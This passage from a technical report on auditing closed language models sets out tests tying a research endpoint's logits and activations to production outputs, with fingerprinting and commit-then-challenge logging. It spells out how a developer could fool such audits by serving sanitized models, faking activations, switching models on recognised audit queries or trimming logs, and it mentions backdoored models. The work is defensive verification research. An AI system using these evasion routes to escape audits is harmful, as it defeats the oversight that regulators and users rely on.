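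In the toy model, suppose the deployed version produces the hidden state (0.6, 0.8) for a prompt and the sanitized version produces (0.8, 0.6). Both states have length 1 and the two versions use the same columns, so both outputs pass the two signature tests even though the versions prefer different tokens. Comparing their log probabilities directly shows a difference of 0.2 for every token.

The signatures can also fail to reveal compression. Finlayson and colleagues expect the ellipse to survive it because developers generally leave the output layer at full precision when they compress the rest of the model. An auditor who relied on the signatures alone could therefore miss both a compressed production model and a sanitized research model.

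The signatures are still useful for explaining a mismatch. In their 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues set out how to interpret changes in a service over time, and the same reasoning applies to two endpoints:

| Log probabilities for the same text | Subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No difference on the tested prompts |
| Different | Same | Different hidden instructions, or retraining that left the output layer alone |
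| Different | Differs in a few directions | LoRA applied to the output layer |
| Different | Different | Full retraining, or another model |

They left the method for recognising LoRA in the output layer to future work, so the third row is a prediction. The last row helps when a developer blames a mismatch on hidden instructions. Instructions change the hidden state but not the columns of *W*, so they cannot move an output into a different subspace. A temperature setting cannot do so either, because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor.

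Because the signatures do not depend on the prompt, an auditor could also use them to test log probabilities that customers had saved and donated, without reading the customers' conversations. The developer would have had no reason to treat the customers' requests as part of an audit.

### Which services return log probabilities

Customers of the leading closed models had less access to log probabilities in late 2026 than in early 2025. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI returned log probabilities for the top 20 tokens, Google's Vertex AI returned them for the top 5, and Anthropic returned none.

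OpenAI has since withdrawn the feature from its most capable models. Its *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, does not support log probabilities or custom temperatures. The entry for GPT-6.2, released on November 17, mentions neither. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, which implies that they can still return log probabilities with reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer it.

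Even a service that returns log probabilities may not do so reliably. A user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that those two models returned log probabilities with reasoning off but returned empty lists when asked for replies in a fixed format.

Google took a similar course. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities on Vertex AI as a way to see why a model had chosen one word over another. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had suddenly stopped working for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that the service was working as intended and no longer returned log probabilities for 3.X models.

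Older and open-weight models are easier to test. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained log probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the other closed services it tried either rejected the request or returned nothing usable. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 (23%) of the 710 services they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities, including those for all the available xAI models and many open-weight ones.

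An auditor of a leading closed model will usually have to negotiate for log probabilities in the access agreement. If a service returns them only with reasoning off, the comparison covers only that mode. The result supports a claim about the reasoning mode only if the specification says that both modes use the same weights. Even then, the developer could route the two kinds of request to different models.

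### Working with a partial list

A list of the 20 likeliest tokens is enough for direct comparison and for log probability tracking. It also allows the auditor to ask pointed questions with one-word answers. The study of AI agents scored GPT-4o's first token as

log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

An auditor could ask both endpoints whether they would mislead a user in some situation and compare the log-odds of "yes" against "no". If one model answers "yes" with a probability of 10% and the other with a probability of 0.1%, both will nearly always answer "no" in a small sample of text, but their scores, −2.2 and −6.9, are far apart. The method fails if either word is missing from the list of log probabilities the service returns, which happened in a few of the study's tests on GPT-4o-mini.

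The linear signature needs many more values because the auditor has to solve for every entry of the hidden state and for the constant that separates logits from log probabilities. If the model has a width of 4,096, any 4,097 values will normally fit, so the auditor needs at least 4,098 to test it. A list of log probabilities for 20 tokens will fit almost any model of that width.

Some services let the auditor obtain the missing values through logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. The auditor adds a large bias *b* to 19 tokens, which pushes them into the top 20 alongside the token *m* that was originally the likeliest. Because the bias does not affect *m*, the auditor can use it to recover each original log probability:

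log *p*ᵢ = log *p*ᵢ′ − *b* + log *p*ₘ − log *p*ₘ′

The primes mark values from the biased request. Getting 4,098 values for one position in a reply takes about 216 requests at 19 tokens per request. However, Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted logit bias after researchers showed that it could expose full outputs.

With only a short list of log probabilities, the ellipse signature can sometimes rule out a model but cannot confirm one. If the toy model's service returned only the first two log probabilities, the difference between them would equal *h*₁ − *h*₂, which cannot exceed 1.41 when the hidden state has length 1. A difference of 2 would therefore rule the model out, but a difference of 0.5 would be consistent with this model and many others. With 20 visible tokens and a width of several thousand, the permitted range is probably so wide that few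 substitute models would fall outside it.

For the signature tests, the access agreement could require the complete list of log probabilities at one position in each reply and the top 20 at every other position. One complete list contains both signatures. If the developer also offers this to ordinary customers, they can work out the model's width and copy its linear signature, which gives the developer a commercial reason to refuse.

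## Tying the reported activations to the tested outputs

The comparisons of text, logits and log probabilities test the research endpoint's outputs, but auditors want white-box access mainly for the activations. Suppose an auditor's detector finds no signs of deception in the activations at layer 20. Even if the endpoint's logits match the production API's perfectly, the developer's server could take those logits from the deployed model and the layer-20 activations from a sanitized one, and return both in one response.

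To rule this out, the auditor has to connect the activations to the outputs one link at a time:

| Link | What the auditor compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state to logits | Logits predicted from the hidden state, with the reported logits and the production log probabilities | Reading the final hidden state |
| Earlier layers to logits | A prompt's logits, with the logits after copying its activations into another run | Reading and overwriting activations |
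| Production service to research endpoint | Compressed activations stored in production, with activations from a replay | Records from the production servers |

No published test appears to cover this whole chain. The tests for the two links inside the research endpoint follow from how a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes its outputs. Researchers have tested compressed activations for the production link, but those tests used a trusted copy of the model. One attempt to connect an internal state to output text, *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), used small networks built for an arithmetic task, not a pretrained language model.

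### From the final hidden state to the logits

The model multiplies its final hidden state *h* by the unembedding matrix *W* to get the logits *z*. The auditor can see *h* and *z* but not *W*, so they can estimate *W* from many pairs. If *H* holds the hidden states from *n* positions as columns and *Z* holds the matching logits, then

*Z* = *W H*

and the least-squares estimate of *W* is

*Ŵ* = *Z H*ᵀ (*H H*ᵀ)⁻¹

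The auditor then takes positions not used in the fit, predicts their logits as *Ŵ h*, and compares the predictions with the logits the endpoint returned.

The fit needs more positions than the hidden state has entries. Otherwise, some matrix will normally fit any pairing perfectly, including hidden states from one model and logits from another. The toy model from the signature tests has a hidden state of two entries, so the states (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) and their logits are just enough to recover the columns of its matrix, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). If the endpoint then returns the logits (1, 0, −1, 0) with the hidden state (0, 1), the fitted matrix predicts (0, 1, 0, −1). That prediction is wrong by 1 for every token, which shows that the hidden state and the logits did not come from the same computation.

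In a real model the predictions will be slightly off even if the developer is honest. If the endpoint returns logits in the common 16-bit format bf16, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and rounding produces a typical error of 0.036. The estimate of *W* absorbs some of this noise too. If the hidden states vary roughly like normal random vectors with *d* entries, and each logit has noise of size *s*, the typical error on new positions is

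*s* √(1 + *d* / (*n* − *d* − 1))

For a hidden state of 4,096 entries, the expected error is about 0.085 with 5,000 positions and 0.04 with 20,000 positions (100 replies of 200 tokens). If the hidden states came from a sanitized model whose logits differed unpredictably from the deployed model's by about 0.05, the error would rise from 0.04 to about 0.07. An auditor could easily see that increase over thousands of positions. Returning the logits in 32-bit format would make the test even more sensitive.

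Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the same algebra to attack commercial services. They saw only the outputs, so they could recover *W* only up to an unknown transformation. After they allowed for that transformation, their estimates for six open models had typical errors of 0.00003 to 0.0006 per weight, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix. An auditor who also has the hidden states faces an easier problem. One of the six models, GPT-2 Small, used only 757 of its 768 hidden dimensions. In such a model *H H*ᵀ has no exact inverse, so the least-squares formula needs a small change, but the predictions still work for any state the model produces.

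The auditor can use the fitted matrix on production data without going through the research endpoint's logits. They replay a production reply, read the hidden state at each position and predict the logits of the tokens on the production API's list. The difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits:

log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ⱼ = *z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ

In the earlier example, "Paris" and "the" had log probabilities of −0.14 and −2.14, so their logits computed from the hidden state should differ by 2. The auditor allows for the variation expected between two services running the same model, as in the direct comparison of log probabilities.

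Before testing, the auditor should confirm where in the network the endpoint reads the hidden state. The logits are a linear function of the hidden state only after the final normalization layer. If the endpoint returns the vector from before that layer, the auditor has to rescale it. Some models also pass the logits through a fixed function that limits extreme values, and the deployment specification should describe this function so that the auditor can undo it.

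An endpoint could pass this test while reporting hidden states in different coordinates from those the model uses. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains that rotating every hidden state and applying the opposite rotation to *W* leaves all the logits unchanged. If an endpoint returned rotated states, the fitted matrix would include the opposite rotation. A detector trained on those states would work about as well, since a rotation loses no information, but a detector built elsewhere for the original coordinates would fail.

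The auditor also learns nothing new about the model's reasoning from this test, because anyone who knows *W* can normally calculate the final hidden state from the logits. The auditor's detector reads layer 20, where the model may represent things that never reach the next-token scores. The final hidden state matters because it gives the auditor a fixed point to which they can connect the earlier layers.

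### From earlier layers to the logits

In a standard transformer, the activations at one layer, taken at every position, contain everything the later layers use. If *X* stands for all the activations leaving layer 20 and *F* for the rest of the network, then

*z* = *F*(*X*)

The prompt affects the logits only through *X*. So if the auditor runs prompt B but overwrites all of its layer-20 activations with those from prompt A, the model should return A's logits. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, because each position in B needs a vector from A.

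In a simplified model, the activation at layer 20 is a single number, and the later layers double it to produce the logit. Prompt A has an activation of 3 and a logit of 6, while prompt B has an activation of 5 and a logit of 10. If the auditor replaces B's activation with A's 3, the logit should be 6. If the endpoint had falsely reported A's activation as 4, the logit would be 8, and the auditor would know that the reported activation had not produced A's logit.

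Researchers often copy activations between prompts, a method called activation patching. They usually copy only a small part of a layer to find out which part affects an answer. Copying the whole layer would be of little use for this, because the architecture already determines the result. But because the result is known in advance, an auditor can use whole-layer copying as a consistency test without having the weights.

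A research service already supports the necessary operations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming library, NNsight, and a shared computing service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The researcher writes ordinary Python code that reads or replaces values inside a model. NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations, and NDIF runs the graph with the model and returns the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, setting three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

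For a Llama model, the copying test takes only a few lines. This version follows the syntax in PyPI's *nnsight* page for version 0.8.4, released in November 2026:

```python
with model.trace(prompt_a, remote=True):
    acts = model.model.layers[20].output.save()
    logits_a = model.output.logits.save()

with model.trace(prompt_b, remote=True):
    model.model.layers[20].output[:] = acts
    logits_copied = model.output.logits.save()
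```

The auditor then compares `logits_copied` with `logits_a`. NDIF hosts only open-weight models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think a commercial developer could offer the same functions while keeping its weights secret. Anthropic has had a similar internal system, Garçon, for inspecting and changing models remotely since at least 2021.

The example uses two separate requests so that the activations pass through the auditor's computer and the server has to compute with the same numbers it reported. If a single request told the server to copy A's activations into B, the server could copy the real ones internally and show the auditor false ones. NDIF normally avoids such transfers because they are slow, but the amount of data is manageable. For a 100-token prompt, the activations at one layer of a model with 4,096 entries per vector take up about 0.8 megabytes in 16-bit format.

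A dishonest server could still recognise the false activations when the auditor sends them back, look up prompt A and return the stored logits. The auditor can make this harder by changing the activations first:

1. The auditor adds a random vector to A's layer-20 activations at a randomly chosen position and puts the result into a run of prompt B.
2. The endpoint returns the logits and the layer-30 activations from this edited run.
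3. The auditor puts those layer-30 activations into a run of a third prompt, C.
4. The logits from C's run should match those from the edited run. The final hidden state from each run should also predict its logits through the matrix *Ŵ*.

The server has no stored answer for an edit the auditor has just invented. A server built for more elaborate deception would recognise that the uploaded activations were A's plus a small change, and apply the same change to the deployed model's activations. To make this harder, the auditor can vary the size of the edits and mix activations from several prompts. No experiment has measured how well this would work against a server designed to cheat. The auditor should begin with edits about as large as the normal difference between two prompts, because very unusual activations may magnify rounding differences.

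If the copying test fails, the auditor should first put A's activations back into a new run of A. If this also fails to reproduce A's logits, the endpoint may have rounded the activations before returning them, or it may read and write them at slightly different points in the network. Returning the activations at higher precision should remove a rounding error, and running the same test on an open-weight model with the same software should reveal a fault in the tool. If neither explains the failure, the reported activations probably did not produce the logits.

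If A's activations reproduce A's output when inserted into A's run but not into B's, the later layers are getting information about B from another source. The server may have cached some of B's earlier results. Some architectures also let later layers use the original tokens or values from much earlier layers. The developer should list these extra inputs in the specification so that the auditor can copy them too. If the mismatch remains once they are copied, the auditor should not rely on any findings from that layer.

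The auditor needs to run these tests at every layer their research uses, and on the prompts that matter to it. Otherwise the endpoint could return genuine activations for layer 30 and false ones for layer 20, or return genuine activations only on prompts that look like tests. Passing at layer 20 shows that the reported activations can produce the reported logits. But a sanitized model would pass at every layer if the endpoint reported its activations accurately, so passing does not show which model is running.

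### Activation fingerprints from production

The production service computes activations for every reply and normally discards them. If the developer stored a compressed version, called a fingerprint, the auditor could replay the same text at the research endpoint and compare the resulting activations with the fingerprint. The fingerprint has to be small because a final hidden state with 4,096 entries takes 8,192 bytes per token, or about 8 terabytes for a billion tokens.

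An audit could work as follows:

1. The production servers store fingerprints for ordinary traffic, and the developer regularly publishes a commitment to them, a short cryptographic value that reveals any later change.
2. The auditor collects replies through ordinary customer accounts.
3. After the developer has published the commitment, the auditor chooses some of those replies and asks for their fingerprints.
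4. The auditor replays the text at the research endpoint, computes new fingerprints from the returned activations and compares them with the stored ones.

Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues proposed alongside Token-DiFR, makes fingerprints by random projection. The production server and the auditor use a shared seed to generate the same matrix *P*, which turns a long activation vector into a much shorter one. If *a* is the production activation and *b* is the one from the replay, the score for that token is

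distance = ‖*P a* − *P b*‖

The symbol ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The method works because random projections roughly preserve the relative distances between vectors.

Suppose *a* is (3, 1, 2, 0), *b* is (3, 1, 1, 0), and the rows of *P* are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The fingerprints are (3, 2) and (2.5, 1.5), which are 0.71 apart, while the full vectors are 1 apart. The projection shrinks distances by a similar factor for honest and dishonest services, so it does not stop the auditor from telling them apart. The auditor averages the distances over several tokens and compares the result with the threshold from the calibration runs.

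*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of fingerprint. Once every 32 tokens, it stores only the 128 largest entries of the final hidden state, since rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. It treats each entry's position and value as a point and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. Each coefficient takes 2 bytes, whereas listing an entry's position and value would take 6.

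With only two points the polynomial is a straight line. If the largest entries are 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 3, the line is

*y* = 2*x* + 3

and the server stores just the 2 and the 3. The auditor replays the text, finds the two largest entries in the new hidden state and evaluates the line at their positions. If they are at positions 1 and 3 again, the line gives 5 and 9, which the auditor compares with the new values. If another model has its largest entries elsewhere, the line gives unrelated numbers. The real method does this with whole numbers modulo a chosen value, which avoids rounding errors. With the modulus included, a fingerprint takes 258 bytes.

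A computer stores each value as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree. Ong and colleagues found that at most 28 exponents differed when the same model ran on different chips or with different software. At least 125 differed when they used another model, and at least 67 differed when they added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos.

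Ong and colleagues say that their method separates 8-bit from 16-bit inference by only a small margin, and that detecting light retraining or slight prompt changes would need a more sensitive method. This is a serious weakness when an auditor is looking for a lightly sanitized model. If the auditor already has full logits, the final hidden state is also the least useful layer to fingerprint, because it contains nearly the same information. Random projection works on the activations of any layer, so the access agreement could require fingerprints from the layers that the auditor studies.

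### How many tokens and bytes the fingerprints need

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997. At false positive rates below 1%, the AUC was 0.985 with two tokens and 1.0000 with four. Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to detect the same change, because a compressed model usually picks the same token as the original, which gives no evidence at that position. Activation-DiFR needs fewer because compression shifts the activations slightly at every position.

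The harder test was an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues looked for the smallest fingerprint that could detect it from 32 tokens with an AUC of at least 0.999, again at false positive rates below 1%:

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, production and replay both on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
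| Qwen3-30B-A3B, production on A100, replay on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

At 0.28 bytes per token, fingerprints for a billion tokens take 280 megabytes. With different chips they take 7.25 gigabytes, which is still small enough to store easily. The larger gap in the last row is another reason to run the research endpoint on the same hardware as production.

Neither method has been tested on a model retrained to hide a particular behaviour. Compression changes the activations on almost every prompt, while a narrow retraining might change them mostly on the prompts it targets. The two-token figure therefore applies to compression and is not a reliable basis for planning a search for a model retrained this way.

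Both methods require the verifier to hold the weights, so the developer's own research endpoint again has to do the replay. *TensorCommitments* (2026) objects that TOPLOC threatens users' privacy by exposing internal states. An auditor can avoid most of this problem by requesting fingerprints only for their own conversations or ones that customers have donated.

### Reconstructing activations from a finished text

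A matching fingerprint does not show that the model wrote the reply, because any model can process a text and produce activations for it, whoever wrote it. A developer could let the deployed model answer a customer, feed the answer to the sanitized model and store the resulting fingerprint. When the auditor replays the reply at a research endpoint running the sanitized model, the fingerprints will match.

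Karvonen and colleagues therefore call such a fingerprint a proof of "reconstructability" rather than of generation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about TOPLOC. Ong and colleagues, who developed TOPLOC, acknowledge that a provider could write replies with a small model and use the large one only to compute the fingerprints. Even *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes cryptographic proofs for closed models, claims only that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, not that a particular chip carried it out.

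The commitment stops the developer from changing fingerprints after learning which replies the auditor has chosen, but it cannot stop the developer from computing those fingerprints with the wrong model. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to testing a provider who tries this. Liu's fingerprints come from a sparse autoencoder, which describes an activation vector as a combination of a few recognisable features. For each position in a reply, the provider records the 32 strongest features at a published layer, and it commits to the whole record before the verifier chooses which positions to inspect.

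Liu considers four strategies for the provider:

| Strategy | Result in Liu's analysis |
|---|---|
| Serve the claimed model and record its features | Passes, as it should |
| Serve a substitute and record the substitute's features | Detected |
| Serve a substitute and record features from a separate run of the claimed model | Passes, but takes 97% as long as honest service |
| Train the substitute to imitate the claimed model's features | Detected at every training budget tested |

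The test rejected all 17 substitutes that Liu tried against three open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. A comparable method, in which the provider computes its evidence only after the verifier asks, missed every one of these substitutes that Liu tried against it, so the commitment matters a good deal. The commitment added at most 2.1% to the computing time when the server handled 32 requests together.

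The strategy that passed matters most for a research endpoint. Liu relies on its cost to deter providers, since a company that has to run the claimed model anyway saves almost nothing by serving a cheaper one. This argument is good against substitution to save money but weak against a developer who wants to hide dangerous behaviour and can afford the computing time. According to Karvonen and colleagues, replaying a text is three to five times faster than generating it, so if the deployed and sanitized models are the same size, false fingerprints would add roughly 20–33% to the cost of each reply. Liu also does not claim to detect a fully retrained model.

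An auditor can narrow this gap by testing both the service's activations and how it chose its tokens. Activation-DiFR reveals almost nothing about that choice. When Karvonen and colleagues had a service use the wrong random seed, Activation-DiFR's AUC was 0.506 with 16 tokens at false positive rates below 1%, about the same as guessing. Token-DiFR detected the wrong seed from 300 tokens with an AUC of 1.0000. The auditor should run both tests on the same replies, checking that the research model would have chosen those tokens with the expected seed and that its activations match the stored fingerprints.

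If the production service does not accept seeds, the auditor can measure the average surprise of the replies instead. With either check, a developer could still store false fingerprints undetected for prompts on which the deployed and sanitized models write the same reply, so the auditor needs prompts that the two models answer differently.

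## Choosing queries so that the audit is not treated as a special case

A prompt that the deployed and sanitized models answer differently helps the auditor only if the deployed model answers it. With audit-time switching, the developer would use the sanitized model to answer suspected audit queries to the production API, and the deployed model to answer all others. The research endpoint also runs the sanitized model, so the auditor would be comparing that model with itself.

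### Why recognisable queries defeat any comparison

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, study relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models. They describe a service that switches between two models as a mixture:

*P*(reply) = (1 − π) *P*(reply from claimed model) + π *P*(reply from other model)

Here π is the probability that a request goes to the other model, which can vary between requests. If the developer recognises a query and sets π to zero for it, the reply comes from exactly the distribution the auditor expects. A test with a 5% false positive rate will then reject this developer's claim 5% of the time, just as it would an honest developer's. Sending more queries or using log probabilities will not raise that rate.

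A developer that recognises most of the auditor's queries can avoid detection nearly as well as one that recognises all of them. In the earlier example, 100 text comparisons had a 98% chance of exposing a developer that altered 10% of its answers. If the developer recognises nine in ten of the queries and leaves those answers unaltered, only 1% of the checks involve altered answers, and the chance of detection falls to 8%.

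An auditor can make switching harder by drawing queries at random from the same population as customers' requests. Any rule based only on the text of a request will then divert the same share of both, so the developer can fool the auditor only by serving the claimed model to customers as well. Zhu and colleagues therefore require a sound test to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic. But the developer may know more about a request than its text, and ordinary traffic rarely involves the behaviour that a safety audit examines. If the two models differ on one request in 10,000, a sample of 300 typical requests has only a 3% chance of including such a request.

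### How the choice of challenges affects detection

*Trust from afar*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the trusted reference and counted the queries needed to detect fine-tuned, compressed, adaptive and backdoored variants. (A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt.) Detection depended mainly on which queries the auditor sent, and less on how the model had been modified.

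An auditor should vary the challenges instead of sending more of the same kind. One responder that switched models passed every challenge made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. Similarly, a backdoored model passed every ordinary set of prompts, but one query designed with the trigger in mind caught it.

The backdoor result is less encouraging for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, because a developer hiding a sanitized model won't say which prompts would reveal the difference, and the auditor may have to guess. The switching responder also had a weakness that a more careful developer might avoid. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test by itself can rule out audit-time switching, and proposes adding a cryptographic proof that ties each reply to a committed model.

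### Sources of production evidence

Researchers who audit social media platforms face a similar choice of evidence. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), most of them work from outputs that they collect directly, through artificial accounts or from volunteers. An auditor of a language model has four main options:

| Source | Can the developer tailor the evidence? | Legal and privacy problems | Reproducibility |
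|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's declared account | Yes | Few | Good, with known prompts and settings |
| Ordinary customer accounts | Only if it recognises them | May breach terms of service without permission | Limited by hidden settings and updates |
| Replies donated by users | Not for the audit when it replies, but it may alter an export later | Sensitive conversations, including details about other people | Often poor, because the full prompt is missing |
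| Logged traffic | Yes, unless it commits to complete records beforehand | Exposes customers who did not volunteer | Good, if the log includes prompts and settings |

A declared account is useful for finding accidental differences, which a developer has no reason to hide, but it is not a trusted stream. The auditor can also send the same prompts through ordinary accounts first and the declared account afterwards. A large gap between the replies would show that the service treats the accounts differently, but not why. *The name is not the model* describes such a gap between two routes to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview. When the same 100 harmful requests were sent through both, graders judged the replies harmful 57% of the time on one route and 12% on the other. The gap remained when both routes reported the same version string.

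Ordinary accounts are a trusted stream only while the developer cannot recognise them, and they must also use the service that the claim covers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through new anonymous accounts and through the closest matching APIs. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs, and changing the system prompt, sampling settings and reasoning settings did not reliably close the gap. The providers did not disclose which checkpoint answered in the chat interface, so the models themselves may have differed. An auditor who tests only the API should not extend the result to the chat product.

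Using undeclared accounts can create legal trouble. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* says that leading companies' terms prohibit independent safety research, which exposes researchers to bans or lawsuits. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five developers' terms in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* and found large differences in how strict and specific the restrictions were. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) includes studies that use fake accounts among the work that anti-fraud laws may hinder.

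European law offers some protection. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) relied on Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, interpreting it as permitting automated accounts that break a platform's terms if the research concerns systemic risks. The act's research provisions apply to very large online platforms and search engines and may not cover a language model API, so written permission in the access agreement is safer.

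The TikTok study also had trouble reproducing earlier audits. It could not determine how much of the difference in results came from changes to TikTok's recommender system rather than flaws in the original studies. Replay partly avoids this problem for language models, because an auditor can save a production reply and replay it months later if the developer keeps the old model available at the research endpoint.

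Donated conversations took place before anyone selected them for the audit, so the developer had little reason to switch models for them. Researchers have already collected many. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) obtained chat histories from 300 users who had exercised their right of access under European data protection law, and the files recorded which model had answered. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) drew on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its sample was not demographically representative, so the rates it found cannot be generalized to all customers.

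The developer produces the chat exports, so it could change a reply or a model name before the user downloads the file. Replies that customers saved when they received them are better evidence. A chat export may also lack the hidden instructions, which the auditor needs for an accurate replay.

Protecting donors' privacy can make replay even less accurate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) removed names and contact details on the donor's device before upload. This is good practice, but replacing "Maria" with "[name]" changes the input and can shift the log probabilities of every later token. The auditor should use conversations that needed no redaction, or ask donors for permission to replay the originals. Even with names removed, readers may infer private traits from the remaining text, a risk that *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines. Replaying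 a donated conversation at the research endpoint also shows the developer which customer donated it.

### Committing to traffic before the auditor chooses

Logged traffic covers far more requests than an auditor could send or collect, but the developer writes the log. In a procedure called commit-then-challenge, the developer has to fix the records before it knows which ones the auditor will inspect:

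1. The production service records each request as it arises, including the full prompt, the reply, the sampling settings and any seed.
2. At short, regular intervals, the developer publishes a commitment to all the new records and states how many there are.
3. The auditor then picks record numbers at random.
4. The developer opens those records, and the auditor checks them against the commitment.
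5. The auditor replays the text at the research endpoint and applies the earlier tests.

With a common hash function, the commitment takes up only 32 bytes, however many records it covers. The developer hashes each record together with a random value, so that nobody can guess the contents, and then hashes the results in pairs until only the commitment, called the root, remains. To open one record out of a million, the developer supplies the record and about 20 other hashes, which take up 640 bytes. The auditor recomputes the root from these, and any change to the record would produce a different root.

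As with activation fingerprints, the order of the steps matters because a developer who knows the sample in advance can prepare evidence for it. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for networks of independent computers that run language models, generates its random choices only after all the commitments are public. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues describe an older method for cloud storage, in which a client checks randomly sampled blocks of data to verify that an untrusted server still holds a file. Their method shows that the server kept the data, but an audit of AI traffic also has to establish that the records were true when the developer made them.

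Commit-then-challenge catches a developer who sends some customers' requests to another model and records the real replies. The sample is chosen only after the replies go out, so the developer cannot reserve the claimed model for requests that the auditor will check. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* treats a record that is missing or does not match its commitment as an outright failure. A replay that gives a different result calls for an investigation, because the cause may be a technical fault.

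The procedure fails if the log is incomplete. Suppose a service handles a million requests and diverts 10,000 of them. If the developer leaves those 10,000 out of the log, every record the auditor opens will pass. The developer could also log a reply from the claimed model in place of the one the customer received.

Receipts would help against both tricks. The service could give every customer a receipt containing a record number and a hash of the logged request and reply. The auditor would collect receipts from ordinary accounts and donors, then check that the records exist and contain the text those customers saw. Again, this works only if the developer cannot predict whose receipts the auditor will check.

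*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement. The server returns a commitment to its logits with every reply, and the auditor behaves like a normal user until the reply arrives, then reveals the audit and demands a proof. Logging and committing reduced throughput by 1% or less on four open-weight models. But the method assumes that the server cannot distinguish the auditor from other users. It also excludes the case where a provider uses extra computing power to serve users another model undetected, and Liu's method has the same gap.

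Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to make logging less dependent on the developer. Devices on the data centre's network cables would hash all traffic crossing them, and inspectors would check that no other connections exist. The proposal is a working draft intended for agreements between rival states, and an ordinary audit probably could not justify so much equipment.

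Even with a complete log, the developer could switch models during the replay, as it could with any production reply it recognises. Cankaya's design avoids this by replaying records on isolated computers that several parties check. An auditor who has only a research endpoint should do the safety research on the opened records, using activations from the same replay that passed the comparison. The developer would then have to falsify those activations, which the copying tests make harder.

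Opening logs also exposes conversations that customers may have expected to stay private. The auditor could ask for consent after drawing the sample, since asking earlier would show the developer whose requests it could divert without being caught. Refusals would leave gaps in the sample, so the auditor should count them and, where possible, contact the customers independently of the developer. Some business customers have contracts that forbid the developer from keeping their conversations. The deployment specification should exclude that traffic from the claim or provide another way to test it.

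### How many records to check

If the developer diverts a share *p* of requests, and the auditor can recognise every diverted request they check, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random checks is

*P*(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1%. The number of checks needed does not depend on total traffic, so 300 are enough whether the service handles a million requests or a billion.

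The same formula gives an upper limit on diversion when the auditor finds no mismatch. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean checks, the auditor can rule out a diversion rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a higher rate would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Cankaya gives these figures for larger and smaller samples:

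| Random checks | Rate ruled out if all pass | Chance of detecting 1% diversion | Chance of detecting 0.1% diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

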